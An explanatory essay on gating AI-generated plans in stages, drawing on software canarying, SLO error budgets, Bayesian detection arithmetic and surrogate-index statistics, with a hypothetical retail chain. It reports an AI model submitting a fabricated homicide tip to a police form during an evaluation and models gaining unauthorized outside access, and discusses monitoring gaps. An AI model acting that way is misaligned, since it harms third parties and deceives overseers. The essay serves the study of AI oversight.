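# Judging AI-Generated Plans in the Real World Without Health Metrics

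## How a software canary decides whether a change is safe

In a staged rollout, someone carries out a small part of a risky change, looks at what happened, and then decides whether to expand it, hold it where it is, or stop. Large software companies release code this way many times a day, using a procedure called canarying. The same procedure is an obvious candidate for AI-written plans that affect organizations, markets or people.

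A *plan* is a set of actions that an AI system proposes for approval before anyone carries it out. A *stage* is a part of the plan's execution, limited in size and time. The *gate* is the decision at the end of a stage to widen, hold or stop the plan, together with the evidence for that decision. In software, the evidence comes from *health metrics*, which are measures that show harm soon enough and clearly enough, and link it to the change reliably enough, to base the decision on. A plan that reprices a shop or reschedules its staff often has no such measure, and comparing it with a working gate is the easiest way to see what is missing.

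### Splitting the traffic

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's published guidance on running large services, describes how engineers test a change on a small share of live traffic, say 5%. The part of the service that receives the change is the *canary*, and the rest, which still runs the old version, is the *control*. Monitoring software records the same measures separately for each. If the canary's error rate stays close to the control's, the rollout continues to a larger share of traffic. If it is much higher, the engineers or a script pause the rollout and reverse the change, or call in someone to investigate.

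A canary is still needed after pre-release testing, because a test environment never matches production exactly and some defects only appear under real traffic. In Google's experience, change is the leading cause of outages.

Two outages at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, show what happens without the split. On November 18, 2025, its network failed for about two hours and ten minutes, and on December 5 it failed for about 25 minutes for 28% of the applications behind it. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) traces both outages to configuration changes. The company already released software in monitored steps with automatic rollback, but configuration changes skipped those steps and reached data centers in hundreds of cities within seconds. Cloudflare's second *Code Orange* post (2026) reports that most internal configuration changes now go out gradually too. For one of the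 company's main systems, customers on the free plan get each change first, so a bad change should break a small percentage of their traffic before the software withdraws it.

### Indicators, objectives and the error budget

The comparison needs something to compare. Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines a *service-level indicator* as a carefully defined quantitative measure of some aspect of the service, such as how long a request takes. A *service-level objective* is the target value for that indicator. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends writing the indicator as a ratio:

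$$\text{indicator} = \frac{\text{good events}}{\text{total events}}$$

The *error budget* is 100% minus the objective. If the objective is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, and the service receives 3 million requests in four weeks, the budget for those weeks is 0.1% of 3 million, or 3,000 errors. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of it.

A canary protects this budget by limiting how much traffic a defect can reach. In Google's worked example, the new version fails 20% of its requests. Released everywhere at once, it would fail 20% of all requests. Released to 5% of traffic, it costs

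$$0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.01,$$

or 1% of requests overall. Putting the two examples together gives a sense of the time this buys. Three million requests in four weeks is about 4,460 an hour. The full release would produce roughly 890 errors an hour and exhaust the budget in under three and a half hours, while the canary would produce about 45 an hour and take 67 hours to do the same damage. (This assumes an even load and no other errors.)

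The same arithmetic makes the defect harder to see. A service-wide error rate of 1% might pass for ordinary noise, and only a breakdown by version shows a 20% error rate in one version and almost no errors in the other. Google also notes that the model covers only availability. Limiting a faulty version to a fifth of users does not limit the harm from a data leak to a fifth, and for harms like that the proportional reduction can disappear.

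### How software scores the comparison

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a central program at Google that evaluates hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. For each change, the program tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control. Each check uses a statistical test to compare the two on one measure, such as the crash rate, and returns pass or fail. If any check fails, the whole evaluation fails. The program needs at least five minutes of data. It deliberately reports no confidence score, because each team would have to invent its own rule for acting on the score.

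Most teams don't configure the tests themselves, so the program learns from past releases which differences are normal for a given service. If a check usually fails for that service, the program discounts the failure. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that an engineer who keeps retrying a dangerous release can therefore train the program to accept it. They also report incidents in which users ignored a failed verdict and pushed a broken release.

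Spinnaker, an open-source tool for deploying software, produces a number instead. Its scoring component, Kayenta, came out of a joint project that Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* announced, building on a system Netflix used internally. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* sets out the calculation:

1. For each metric, a Mann-Whitney U test compares the canary's readings with the baseline's. This test works on the ranking of the values and doesn't assume a bell curve. The judge flags a metric only if the 98% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly outside a tolerance band around zero, and the difference also exceeds whatever limit the team has set.
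2. Metrics belong to groups, such as errors or latency (response time). A group's score is the percentage of its metrics that pass.
3. The overall score is a weighted average of the group scores. If a metric that the team has marked as critical fails badly enough, the overall score drops to 0.

Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a three-hour canary, split into three one-hour runs, with at least 50 data points per metric. A run that scores below 75 ends the canary at once, and the last run must score at least 95 for the release to go ahead. The score is a weighted tally of passed checks, not the probability that the release is safe. For example, if a run has two equally weighted groups, and all four error metrics and four of five latency metrics pass, the groups score 100 and 80, for an average of 90. That score lets the canary continue after the first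 or second hour but fails the release after the third. Spinnaker tells teams to tune the thresholds to their own service.

A metric passes when the test detects no significant difference, either because there is none or because the data are too noisy to tell. In one of Spinnaker's own examples, latency rises by 23%, above the allowed 20%, but the metric still passes because the readings vary so much. By default, a metric with no readings is left out of the score, and a group with no readings effectively scores 100, although the canary fails automatically if half or more of all its metrics are empty. These defaults are sensible for a service with thousands of requests a minute, where missing data is rare, but they would be dangerous where it is common.

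A team can test its canary set-up before relying on it. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* recommends running a known bad version, which should fail, and comparing two identical versions, which should always pass.

### What a measure needs before it can drive the gate

These statistical methods don't help if the metrics are poor. "Good health metrics are surprisingly rare," Davidovič and Beyer write about Google, where engineers can record almost anything a program does. They want metrics that are stable when the service is healthy and change drastically when it isn't. Google's cautions about choosing them can be summarized as four conditions.

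**The measure indicates a real problem.** For a website, failed requests and slow responses are good measures because users suffer from both. Processor usage is worse because it can rise without users noticing, and operators learn to switch off a canary that keeps raising false alarms. Even failed requests need careful interpretation, because a "page not found" error may mean that the new version has lost a page or that somebody posted a mistyped link on a popular forum. Google advises ranking possible measures by how well they reflect problems users would perceive, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. It also acknowledges that what users care about is often difficult or impossible to measure, so teams end up using a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for the outcome because it is easier to obtain.

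A canary metric should respond before the canary ends. Google gives the example of a 30-minute canary judged by errors per hour. If an unrelated fault causes errors shortly before the canary starts, the hourly figure includes them, and the release fails because of errors it didn't cause. The interval over which a metric is computed should therefore be no longer than the canary. Google also says the canary must last at least as long as one unit of work. A web request takes seconds, but encoding a video can take far longer, and a canary that stops halfway through leaves no finished video to inspect.

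**Any difference should come from the change.** Comparing a service before and after a release is risky because almost every metric changes over time. After a Monday release, the comparison may be between a weekend and a working day. Running the canary and control side by side removes most of this problem. Spinnaker also recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version alongside the canary, with the same size and traffic, because a program that has been running for weeks has warm caches and a new one doesn't.

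**The comparison assumes that the canary doesn't affect the control.** The two versions often share databases and networks, so a bad canary can slow the control down too. It can also affect the control through a client, if its response changes the client's next request and that request goes to the control. If both versions get worse together, the difference between them stays small and the canary looks fine. Google therefore recommends checking absolute targets, such as the service-level objective, along with the comparison.

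Another condition, arguably, is that nobody designed the new version to score well on the canary's metrics. Google doesn't list this condition, probably because ordinary releases meet it without any effort. An AI system's plan doesn't meet it if the system planned toward a sales target and the plan is then judged on sales.

Because these conditions are hard to meet, Google allows metrics that only partly meet them. The first stage reaches few users and relies on the most obvious signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages reach more users, so they can use metrics that need more data to interpret.

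### Why gate an AI plan in stages

Part of the case for treating an AI system's plans this way comes from the *open agency model*, a proposal for organizing AI systems by Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. He contrasts it with a single agent that forms a plan internally and then acts on it. In an open agency, several generative models propose plans, and separate systems criticize and compare them. Agents with limited tasks then carry out the chosen plan in increments, with schedules and budgets, while independent monitoring guides its revision. In his 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, humans choose among the plans with advice from competing AI systems.

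Drexler argues that this arrangement can make use of AI systems that nobody fully trusts. In *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks*, his follow-up on language models, he stresses keeping the stakes of any one proposal, evaluation or action low, so that systems which "occasionally make serious mistakes" can still do ambitious work. He also argues that collusion among proposers, critics and monitors is hard to sustain when there are many systems with different training, opposed roles and restricted communication. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he adds that human institutions already run large projects this way, with planners, decision-makers, operating units and auditors, none of whom controls the whole.

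This is a good argument for stages, but it assumes the monitoring is adequate. Drexler would have overseers check budgets, milestones and regulatory compliance, and a plan can satisfy all of those while hurting people. Low stakes per step also help only if overseers find a mistake in one step before the next step builds on it. Software teams use the health metric to catch such mistakes in time.

Approval in stages also has a practical appeal. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a dilemma in supervising an agent that acts in the world. With too many requests for approval, people click "approve" by reflex, and with too few, the agent can do irreversible damage. Existing systems strike this balance differently. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a framework in use at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in California.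 The framework writes out a complete plan before doing anything, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps. They review the plan before there are any results to look at.

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) had a researcher approve a whole campaign of chemistry measurements at once. The approval covered the objective, the method, the samples the agent could use and a maximum number of injections into the instrument, and the agent then worked within those limits without asking again. During one stretch of almost eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 samples without a message from the researcher. Software checked every request and refused one that arrived before the researcher had enabled execution. However, approval fixes the size of a stage only if enlarging the stage also requires approval, and here an increase bypassed the procedure.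 About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher wanted every sample measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly into the database.

### A retail chain as a running example

A hypothetical retail chain illustrates the difference from software. It has 200 stores, each with 5,000 customers and 40 employees, or 1 million customers and 8,000 employees in total. An AI system proposes a plan to change prices, work schedules and supplier terms, and management approves a first stage in 10 stores.

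Those 10 stores are the canary and the other 190 are the control. The stage covers 5% of the chain, the same share as in Google's example, and reaches 50,000 customers and 400 employees. If the plan harms one in five of the customers it reaches, launching it in every store would harm 200,000 people, while the first stage would harm 10,000, or 1% of all customers. Starting small limits the harm without any measurement, as long as the harm stays inside the 10 stores and the chain doesn't expand the plan. But the chain intends to expand it, and to decide whether it should, it first needs a way to find out that those 10,000 people were harmed.

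Some faults are easy to detect. If the new prices don't match what the tills charge, refunds and complaints will jump within a day, only in the 10 stores, and the chain can use the refund rate much as a website uses its rate of failed requests. The rest of the plan is harder to test because a canary should last at least one unit of work. A work schedule takes one full rota to complete, perhaps two weeks, though an employee may take months to decide to leave over it. If the chain negotiates with its suppliers once a year, one unit of work under the new supplier terms lasts a year, so the canary has to run for twelve months instead of three hours.

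## What monitoring of AI agents counts, and what a quiet stage proves

The chain will have plenty of data. An AI agent is a system that carries out steps itself through software tools, and it can log every price it changes and every email it sends to a supplier. Monitoring software can chart those entries within seconds. Whether the charts would reveal 10,000 harmed customers depends on what they count.

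A team can measure three aspects of an agent's work. *Operation* is whether the system runs, which the team tracks with standard software measures such as errors and latency. *Conduct* is whether the agent's actions follow the rules, so the team counts policy violations and unusual tool calls. *Effects* are what the actions do to the world, such as what customers pay and whether employees can tolerate their new hours.

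An agent could raise the price of baby formula in stores with no competitor nearby, and monitoring could show no problem with its operation or conduct even though parents pay more. The price file loads without an error, the new price is within the range management approved, and the agent used only permitted tools. This gap between monitoring results and harm hardly exists on a website, because a failed request itself harms the user. Operational measures are therefore more reliable for judging a software canary than a pricing plan.

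### What the 2026 proposals would measure

Recent proposals for gating AI agents mostly pick indicators of operation and conduct. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, deals with agents that rewrite their own prompts, memories or tools. Such an agent may keep a change that only suits the tasks it has just seen. Lonkar's procedure freezes the changed agent, tests it on fresh cases, and only then allows a canary of limited size. To get that far, the change must clearly beat the current version on at least one primary objective, without falling too far below a fixed reference version on any protected capability. If $\Delta_r$ is the difference in average score on measure $r$, the two requirements are

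$$\Delta_r \ge \delta_r \ \text{ for at least one primary objective,}$$

$$\Delta_r \ge -\epsilon_r \ \text{ for every protected capability.}$$

The team fixes the margins $\delta_r$ and $\epsilon_r$ before it sees any results. Suppose the margins are 0.05 for task completion and 0.02 for reliability. An update that raises completion from 0.80 to 0.86 and lowers reliability from 0.95 to 0.94 would meet both requirements, if the team has enough cases to trust the differences. The update must also pass every mandatory check, however high its scores are.

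Lonkar's examples of measures are task performance, generalization, retention, reliability, efficiency and calibration (roughly, whether the agent's confidence matches its accuracy). The examples of mandatory checks are tool permissions, data access limits, resource limits and human approval. None of these ten directly concerns what happens to people outside the system, though task performance could come close if a team defined the task that way.

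Lonkar offers the measures as an illustration and leaves the choice to each application. The retail chain could add "customers aren't overcharged" as a protected capability, but it would then need a score for every test case and a trusted procedure for assigning it, which it lacks. Lonkar also warns that restoring an agent's old configuration can't undo what the agent has already done in the outside world. Lonkar tests the paper's statistics in a simulation but doesn't try the procedure on a real agent.

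Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) survey the safety and security of AI agents in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* and suggest measures for deciding whether to release an agent. They want teams to examine how an agent worked as well as whether it succeeded, because a small early error can grow over many steps. Their main examples are constraint violations, the completeness of the agent's logged trace, and how often attacks on the agent succeed. They also suggest measuring two outcomes, task success and catastrophic risk.

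Catastrophic risk is about effects, but a plan that costs each of 10,000 customers a few dollars isn't a catastrophe, and it violates no constraint unless somebody wrote one that covers it. The survey's controls are also within the agent's own workflow. They include input filters, checks of the plan against its constraints, limits on tools, diagnostics, and logs. Even a complete log of that workflow can end when the agent sends a new price, and so leave out the effect on customers.

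Conduct is still worth measuring, because a forbidden tool call shows up at once, nobody has to work out what caused it, and software can often block it before it does any damage. But these measures cover only the harms that somebody foresaw well enough to write a rule about.

### What practitioners say they can't measure

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) found similar difficulties in AI monitoring more generally. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The team did the work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, which published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report sorts monitoring into six categories, and the right-hand column below applies each one to the retail chain.

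| Category | What a team checks | A question for the retail chain |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Do the agent's prices follow the pricing policy it was given? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure provides steady service | Do new prices reach the tills on time? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do store managers understand the rotas well enough to correct them? |
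| Security | Whether the system is open to attack or misuse | Can a supplier hide instructions to the agent in an email? |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and policies | Do the rotas leave the legal rest periods? |
| Large-scale impacts | System properties with wide downstream impacts | Are customers and employees worse off? |

One workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," and several of the papers make the same point. Other participants wanted thresholds for deciding when a deviation calls for action. One pointed out that it can be unclear how to respond even after someone detects an anomaly. A gate needs answers to all three problems before the stage starts.

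Effects on people mostly belong in the large-scale category, where participants were still asking how to define impact. Rao and colleagues found no settled metrics for whether a system benefits people. They also found that incident databases, which record events one by one, are poorly suited to harm that is spread out. One question, from a paper they cite, is how such a database could capture harm "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level." Slightly higher prices in 10 stores fit that description. Downloadable models add another difficulty because there may be no central party that can monitor their use. One participant thought finance was ahead of other sectors because it has refined ways to find indicators of harm.

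Even the definition of the category refers to measuring *properties of the system* that have wide impacts, rather than the impacts themselves. It would cover a property of a pricing agent but not its effect on a family's grocery bill. To keep the work manageable, Rao and colleagues limit their scope to an AI system and the components it interacts with directly, and exclude societal indicators and broader economic trends. That limit is sensible for a document about monitoring AI systems, but it leaves out much of the evidence for judging a plan.

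Participants also named the *streetlight effect* as a likely cause of the imbalance. This is the habit of searching where data are easy to get. The team that runs an agent owns the logs of its operation and conduct. Evidence of the agent's effects, if anybody keeps it, is scattered among customers, employees, suppliers and public agencies.

The NIST document lists what practitioners find hard but doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. Its literature search stopped in June 2025, which is a long time ago for AI agents. The examples in the two 2026 papers suggest the gap remains, though two papers are weak evidence about a whole field.

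### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 took an action in the real world that neither Anthropic nor the recipient noticed for more than two months. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and had a form for tips.

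Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's account of the model's instructions. They barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but didn't forbid submitting forms. On July 18, the model submitted a tip about a real killing. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

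The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic came across the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic therefore took 72 days to discover the tip and 81 days to tell the police. The police called the delay "unacceptable."

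Two days after the notification, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). One of its four categories of behavior is Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

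Each kind of measure could miss this. An operational monitor would record a successfully submitted form as a task going well. A conduct monitor that checked actions against the written instructions would have found no ban on forms. A thoughtful reviewer might count a false murder tip as "destructive," but a simple automated check would need that spelled out. The police were best placed to notice any effects, but they never saw the tip because it was marked as spam. This kept it from wasting an investigator's time, but it also prevented the complaint that would have alerted Anthropic.

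The discovery came from the logs, so reviewing records of conduct can expose a problem that no rule anticipated. But if the test had been a 30-day stage of a plan, the stage would have ended without an alarm, and Anthropic would have found the tip six weeks later.

### How much a pass is worth

The silence from Philadelphia was very weak evidence that the test had gone well, because the police would probably have been silent even if it had gone badly. The same reasoning applies to any gate. *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the revision.

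Let $p$ be the chance, before the stage, that the plan is harmful. The *detection probability* $D$ is the chance that the gate raises an alarm during the stage if the plan is in fact harmful, and $f$ is the chance of an alarm if the plan is harmless. After a stage with no alarm,

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{p(1-D)}{p(1-D) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose the chance of harm is 20% beforehand and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Out of 1,000 plans, 200 are harmful and 800 are harmless, and the gate passes 760 of the harmless ones. If the detection probability is 0.9, the gate also passes 20 harmful plans, so about 2.6% of the 780 plans that pass are harmful. If the detection probability is only 0.1, the gate passes 180 harmful plans, which is about 19% of the 940 that pass.

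| Detection probability | Harmful plans that pass | All plans that pass | Chance of harm after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 780 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 860 | 11.6% |
| 0.3 | 140 | 900 | 15.6% |
| 0.1 | 180 | 940 | 19.1% |
| 0.05 | 190 | 950 | 20.0% |

In the last row, harmful plans trigger the alarm as often as harmless ones, so a pass gives management no information. A pass in the row above is only slightly more informative. If management had started with a 2% chance of harm instead of 20%, a pass with a detection probability of 0.1 would leave it at 1.9%. In both cases the stage barely changes people's estimate of harm, though they can now say the plan has passed a test.

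A low detection probability also makes the alarms less reliable. At 0.9, 180 of the 220 alarms (82%) are genuine, but at 0.1 only 20 of 60 are. People who investigate would then find nothing two times out of three, and I expect they would stop investigating fairly soon.

Could the chain make up for a weak gate by running more stages? Each pass multiplies the odds of harm by

$$\frac{1-D}{1-f} = \frac{0.90}{0.95} \approx 0.947.$$

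If every stage were an independent chance to catch the problem, five passes would lower the 20% to about 16%, and it would take 42 passes to lower it as much as a single pass with a detection probability of 0.9. But the stages usually won't be independent. If nobody measures what the plan harms, later stages will miss the harm too, even as the plan reaches far more people.

### Where detection gets lost

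A detection probability can easily fall to 0.1, because several things have to go right before a harmful plan sets off a justified alarm. Suppose the retail chain's new work schedules are bad enough to drive employees out. The probabilities below are invented, and each one assumes that the conditions above it hold.

1. The chain measures the thing that the plan harms (0.8). It probably counts resignations, but it may not count the employees who stay and can no longer arrange childcare.
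2. The harm arrives before the stage ends (0.3), although people can take months to decide to leave.
3. There are enough cases to stand out from normal variation (0.6). The first stage covers only 400 employees, and some of them would have left anyway.
4. The chain can attribute the difference to the plan (0.8), and not, for example, to a new warehouse nearby that pays better.
5. Nothing has corrupted the measure (0.85). A store manager who wants the stage to succeed might talk people into postponing their resignations until it's over.

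Multiplying them gives

$$D \approx 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.85 \approx 0.10.$$

(This leaves out the chance that a false alarm happens to go off on a harmful plan. Including it raises the detection probability to about 0.14 and leaves the chance of harm after a pass at about 18%.)

The gate misses nine in ten harmful plans even though four of the five values are above 0.5. To catch 90% of harmful plans, each of the five would have to be about 0.98. That is realistic for a software defect that makes a fifth of requests fail, because the service already counts failed requests, the failures appear within seconds and in large numbers, and comparison with the control identifies which version is responsible.

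The product can never be higher than its smallest factor. If the chain perfected everything except timing, detection would rise only to 0.3, and a pass would still leave a 16% chance of harm. Improving only the timing, from 0.3 to 0.9, would lift detection to about 0.29 and leave about the same chance of harm. The timing is the obvious place to start, but the chain would have to improve the other factors too.

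The word "assumes" in the description of the list matters when using real estimates. Harm that takes years to appear is often also hard to attribute, but those late cases have already dropped out by the fourth step. The right figure for that step is therefore how often harm *that arrived in time* can be attributed. Using the rate for all harm would count the same difficulty twice and make the gate look worse than it is.

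The opposite mistake is probably more common, especially at the first step, where a team may believe it is looking at everything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. To find cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The first scan gave no evidence about these transcripts, however well it examined the ones it covered. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

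Unlike a software team, the chain can't test its gate with a known bad version, because it would be wrong to give 400 people a harmful schedule just to see whether an alarm goes off. It will have to estimate most of the factors, and should do so separately for each kind of harm. For prices that don't match the tills, all five factors may be close to 1, so a quiet fortnight is good evidence that the tills are fine, but it is very little evidence about whether the staff are about to leave.

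## Harm that arrives late: judging a plan by early measurements

Suppose the retail chain's new work schedules will eventually cause 20 of the 400 employees in the pilot stores to resign. Half of those resignations come within six months, half of the rest within the next six, and so on. After $t$ months, the share of the harm that has appeared is

$$F(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/6}.$$

| Time since the start | Share of the harm that has appeared | Extra resignations so far |
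|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 5% | 1 |
| 3 months | 29% | 6 |
| 6 months | 50% | 10 |
| 1 year | 75% | 15 |
| 20 months | 90% | 18 |
| 2 years | 94% | 19 |

After two weeks the chain would have one extra resignation, which nobody could tell apart from ordinary turnover. In the earlier estimate of the detection probability, the chance that the harm arrives in time was 0.3, which on this curve corresponds to a stage of about three months. A two-week stage would reduce that chance to 0.05 and the overall detection probability from 0.10 to below 0.02. Raising the chance that the harm arrives in time to 0.9 would take a stage of 20 months.

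If the chain doubles the number of stores using the plan every two weeks, all 200 stores will be using it after ten weeks. By then, 23% of the harm in the first ten stores will have appeared, and none of the harm in the last 40.

The curve is an assumption, but some real effects build up this way. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe ten changes to the ads on Google's search pages. After each one, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve. Effects on social media can be faster. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report that when a platform changes how it ranks posts, half of the effect on daily use appears within about a month. At that speed, two weeks would show 28% of it. Harm tied to a particular date, such as that of the chain's yearly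 supplier negotiations, does not follow this curve.

### Predicting the outcome instead of waiting for it

Most organizations can't wait 20 months between stages, but they can look for a *surrogate*, an early measure that predicts the plan's effect on a later outcome. Cancer researchers use tumor size as a surrogate for survival, and the chain could use missed shifts as a surrogate for resignations.

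Correlation with the outcome isn't enough. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition. Write $W$ for whether a person is subject to the plan, $S$ for the surrogate, $Y$ for the later outcome and $X$ for the person's background before the plan began. Prentice's condition is

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X,$$

which means that once $S$ and $X$ are known, $W$ gives no further information about $Y$. Take two employees of the same age and seniority who have missed the same number of shifts, one in a pilot store and one elsewhere. If the condition holds, they are equally likely to resign. It fails if the new schedules exhaust people who never miss a shift.

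A single measure rarely captures everything a plan does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. The chain would need two sets of data. Its old personnel records contain the early measures and the later resignations, but nothing about the plan. The pilot has the plan and the early measures, but the resignations haven't happened yet. The method links them in three steps:

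1. Use the old records to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and background, $\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s, X=x]$. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
2. Apply the model to every employee in the pilot and control stores.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control stores from the average in the pilot stores. If the chain chose the pilot stores at random, the estimated effect is

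$$\hat\tau = \bar\mu_{\text{pilot}} - \bar\mu_{\text{control}}.$$

In a linear model, this amounts to multiplying the plan's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in the old records. Suppose that in the old records each extra missed shift per month goes with a 6-point higher chance of resigning within a year, and each extra request to swap shifts with a 2-point higher chance. If the pilot raises missed shifts by 0.3 a month and swap requests by 0.5, the predicted effect is

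$$0.06 \times 0.3 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.028,$$

or about 11 extra resignations among 400 employees. The chain could have that estimate after the second month.

The estimate is right only if three assumptions hold. The pilot and control groups must be comparable at the start, which random assignment takes care of. Prentice's condition must hold for the early measures taken together. And the relationship in the old records must still apply in the pilot, an assumption that Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. They prove that the data available at that point can't contradict these assumptions. The chain could test them only once it knew who had resigned, when it would no longer need the prediction.

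### Tests against outcomes that are already known

Researchers can check the method on old experiments by hiding the late results and trying to predict them. Athey and colleagues did this with a California program from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. They trained an index on three other places in California that ran the program, then applied it to early data from Riverside County, where the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. Assuming after a year and a half that the effect so far would continue would have given a prediction of 11.7 points, which was too high because the benefit later faded. The index predicted 6.1 points from the same period's data.

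That is a good result, though a year and a half is a long time to collect data. With only the first three months of data, the index predicted 1.1 points. The result also depended heavily on the assumptions. Without Prentice's condition, the same data could only place the effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points, a range that includes serious harm. The comparability assumption failed a statistical test, even though the estimate was close.

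The index was useful sooner in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), where its estimates of an effect on revenue after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But choosing whom to target by maximizing revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms, comparing predictions from the first 14 days with direct measurements after 63 days. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. For every 100 changes that qualified for launch on the 63-day result, the 14-day index would have launched 65 and missed 35 (a *recall* of 65%). It would also have launched about 17 that didn't qualify, so the longer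 test supported 79% of its launches (the *precision*). None of the unsupported launches was significantly harmful at 63 days.

These figures overstate how well the index would work as a safety gate. About 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant effect, so a rule that always answered "no effect" would have agreed with that share of them. (The index found no significant effect in 86.5% of cases, which should cap its agreement with the 63-day results at 92.5%, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.) The task was also fairly easy, because the index used early readings of the same measure it was predicting, and the first 14 days make up 22% of a 63-day average.

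Netflix's launch rule is also safer than the rule a gate might use. Netflix launches a change only when the result is significantly good, so noisy data keep the change out, whereas a software canary lets a change through when the data are noisy. Netflix can also tolerate missing a third of its improvements. Zhang and colleagues calculate that about 53% more two-week tests would make up for the misses, and shorter tests free up more than enough capacity for that. The chain has only one plan, and it needs to know how often an index catches harmful changes, which recall for improvements doesn't measure.

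### How an early measure can improve while the outcome worsens

Suppose the chain judges its new prices by how often customers visit in the first month, because in the past, frequent visitors were usually still customers a year later. The new prices are lower for large purchases, which pleases regular customers, and higher for small ones, which annoys occasional customers. The figures are invented.

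| | Regular customers (80%) | Occasional customers (20%) | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per month, old prices | 8 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Visits per month, new prices | 9 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Still customers after a year, old prices | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Still customers after a year, new prices | 95% | 40% | 84% |

In the old records, a customer's chance of staying is about 5.8 points higher for each extra monthly visit, because $(95-60)/(8-2) \approx 5.8$. Average visits rise by 0.7, so the index predicts that retention will rise by about 4 points, but it falls by 4 points. Management expects to keep 2,000 more of the pilot stores' 50,000 customers and instead keeps 2,000 fewer.

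Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate usually goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example from video streaming. A change can greatly increase viewing among subscribers who were never likely to leave, and slightly reduce it among those who were. The problem arises because the surrogate and the outcome share a cause. Regular customers visit often and stay because the store suits them, so getting them to visit more often doesn't make them more loyal. The chain could have noticed the problem by looking separately at occasional customers, whose visits fell by a quarter, but it would have had to know to split the data that way.

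The paradox can also arise when a treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a cancer drug that shrinks tumors but carries a long-term risk of lethal toxicity. The best-known case involves drugs that suppress premature heartbeats. Doctors prescribed them because people who have these heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, but according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, they had no verified evidence that the drugs prevented sudden deaths.

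The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the practice on patients whose extra heartbeats, the surrogate measure, were already known to respond to the drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). At the placebo group's death rate, about 37 fewer patients on the drugs would have died. The risk of dying from an abnormal heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to reduce, was 3.6 times as high as in the placebo group, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.

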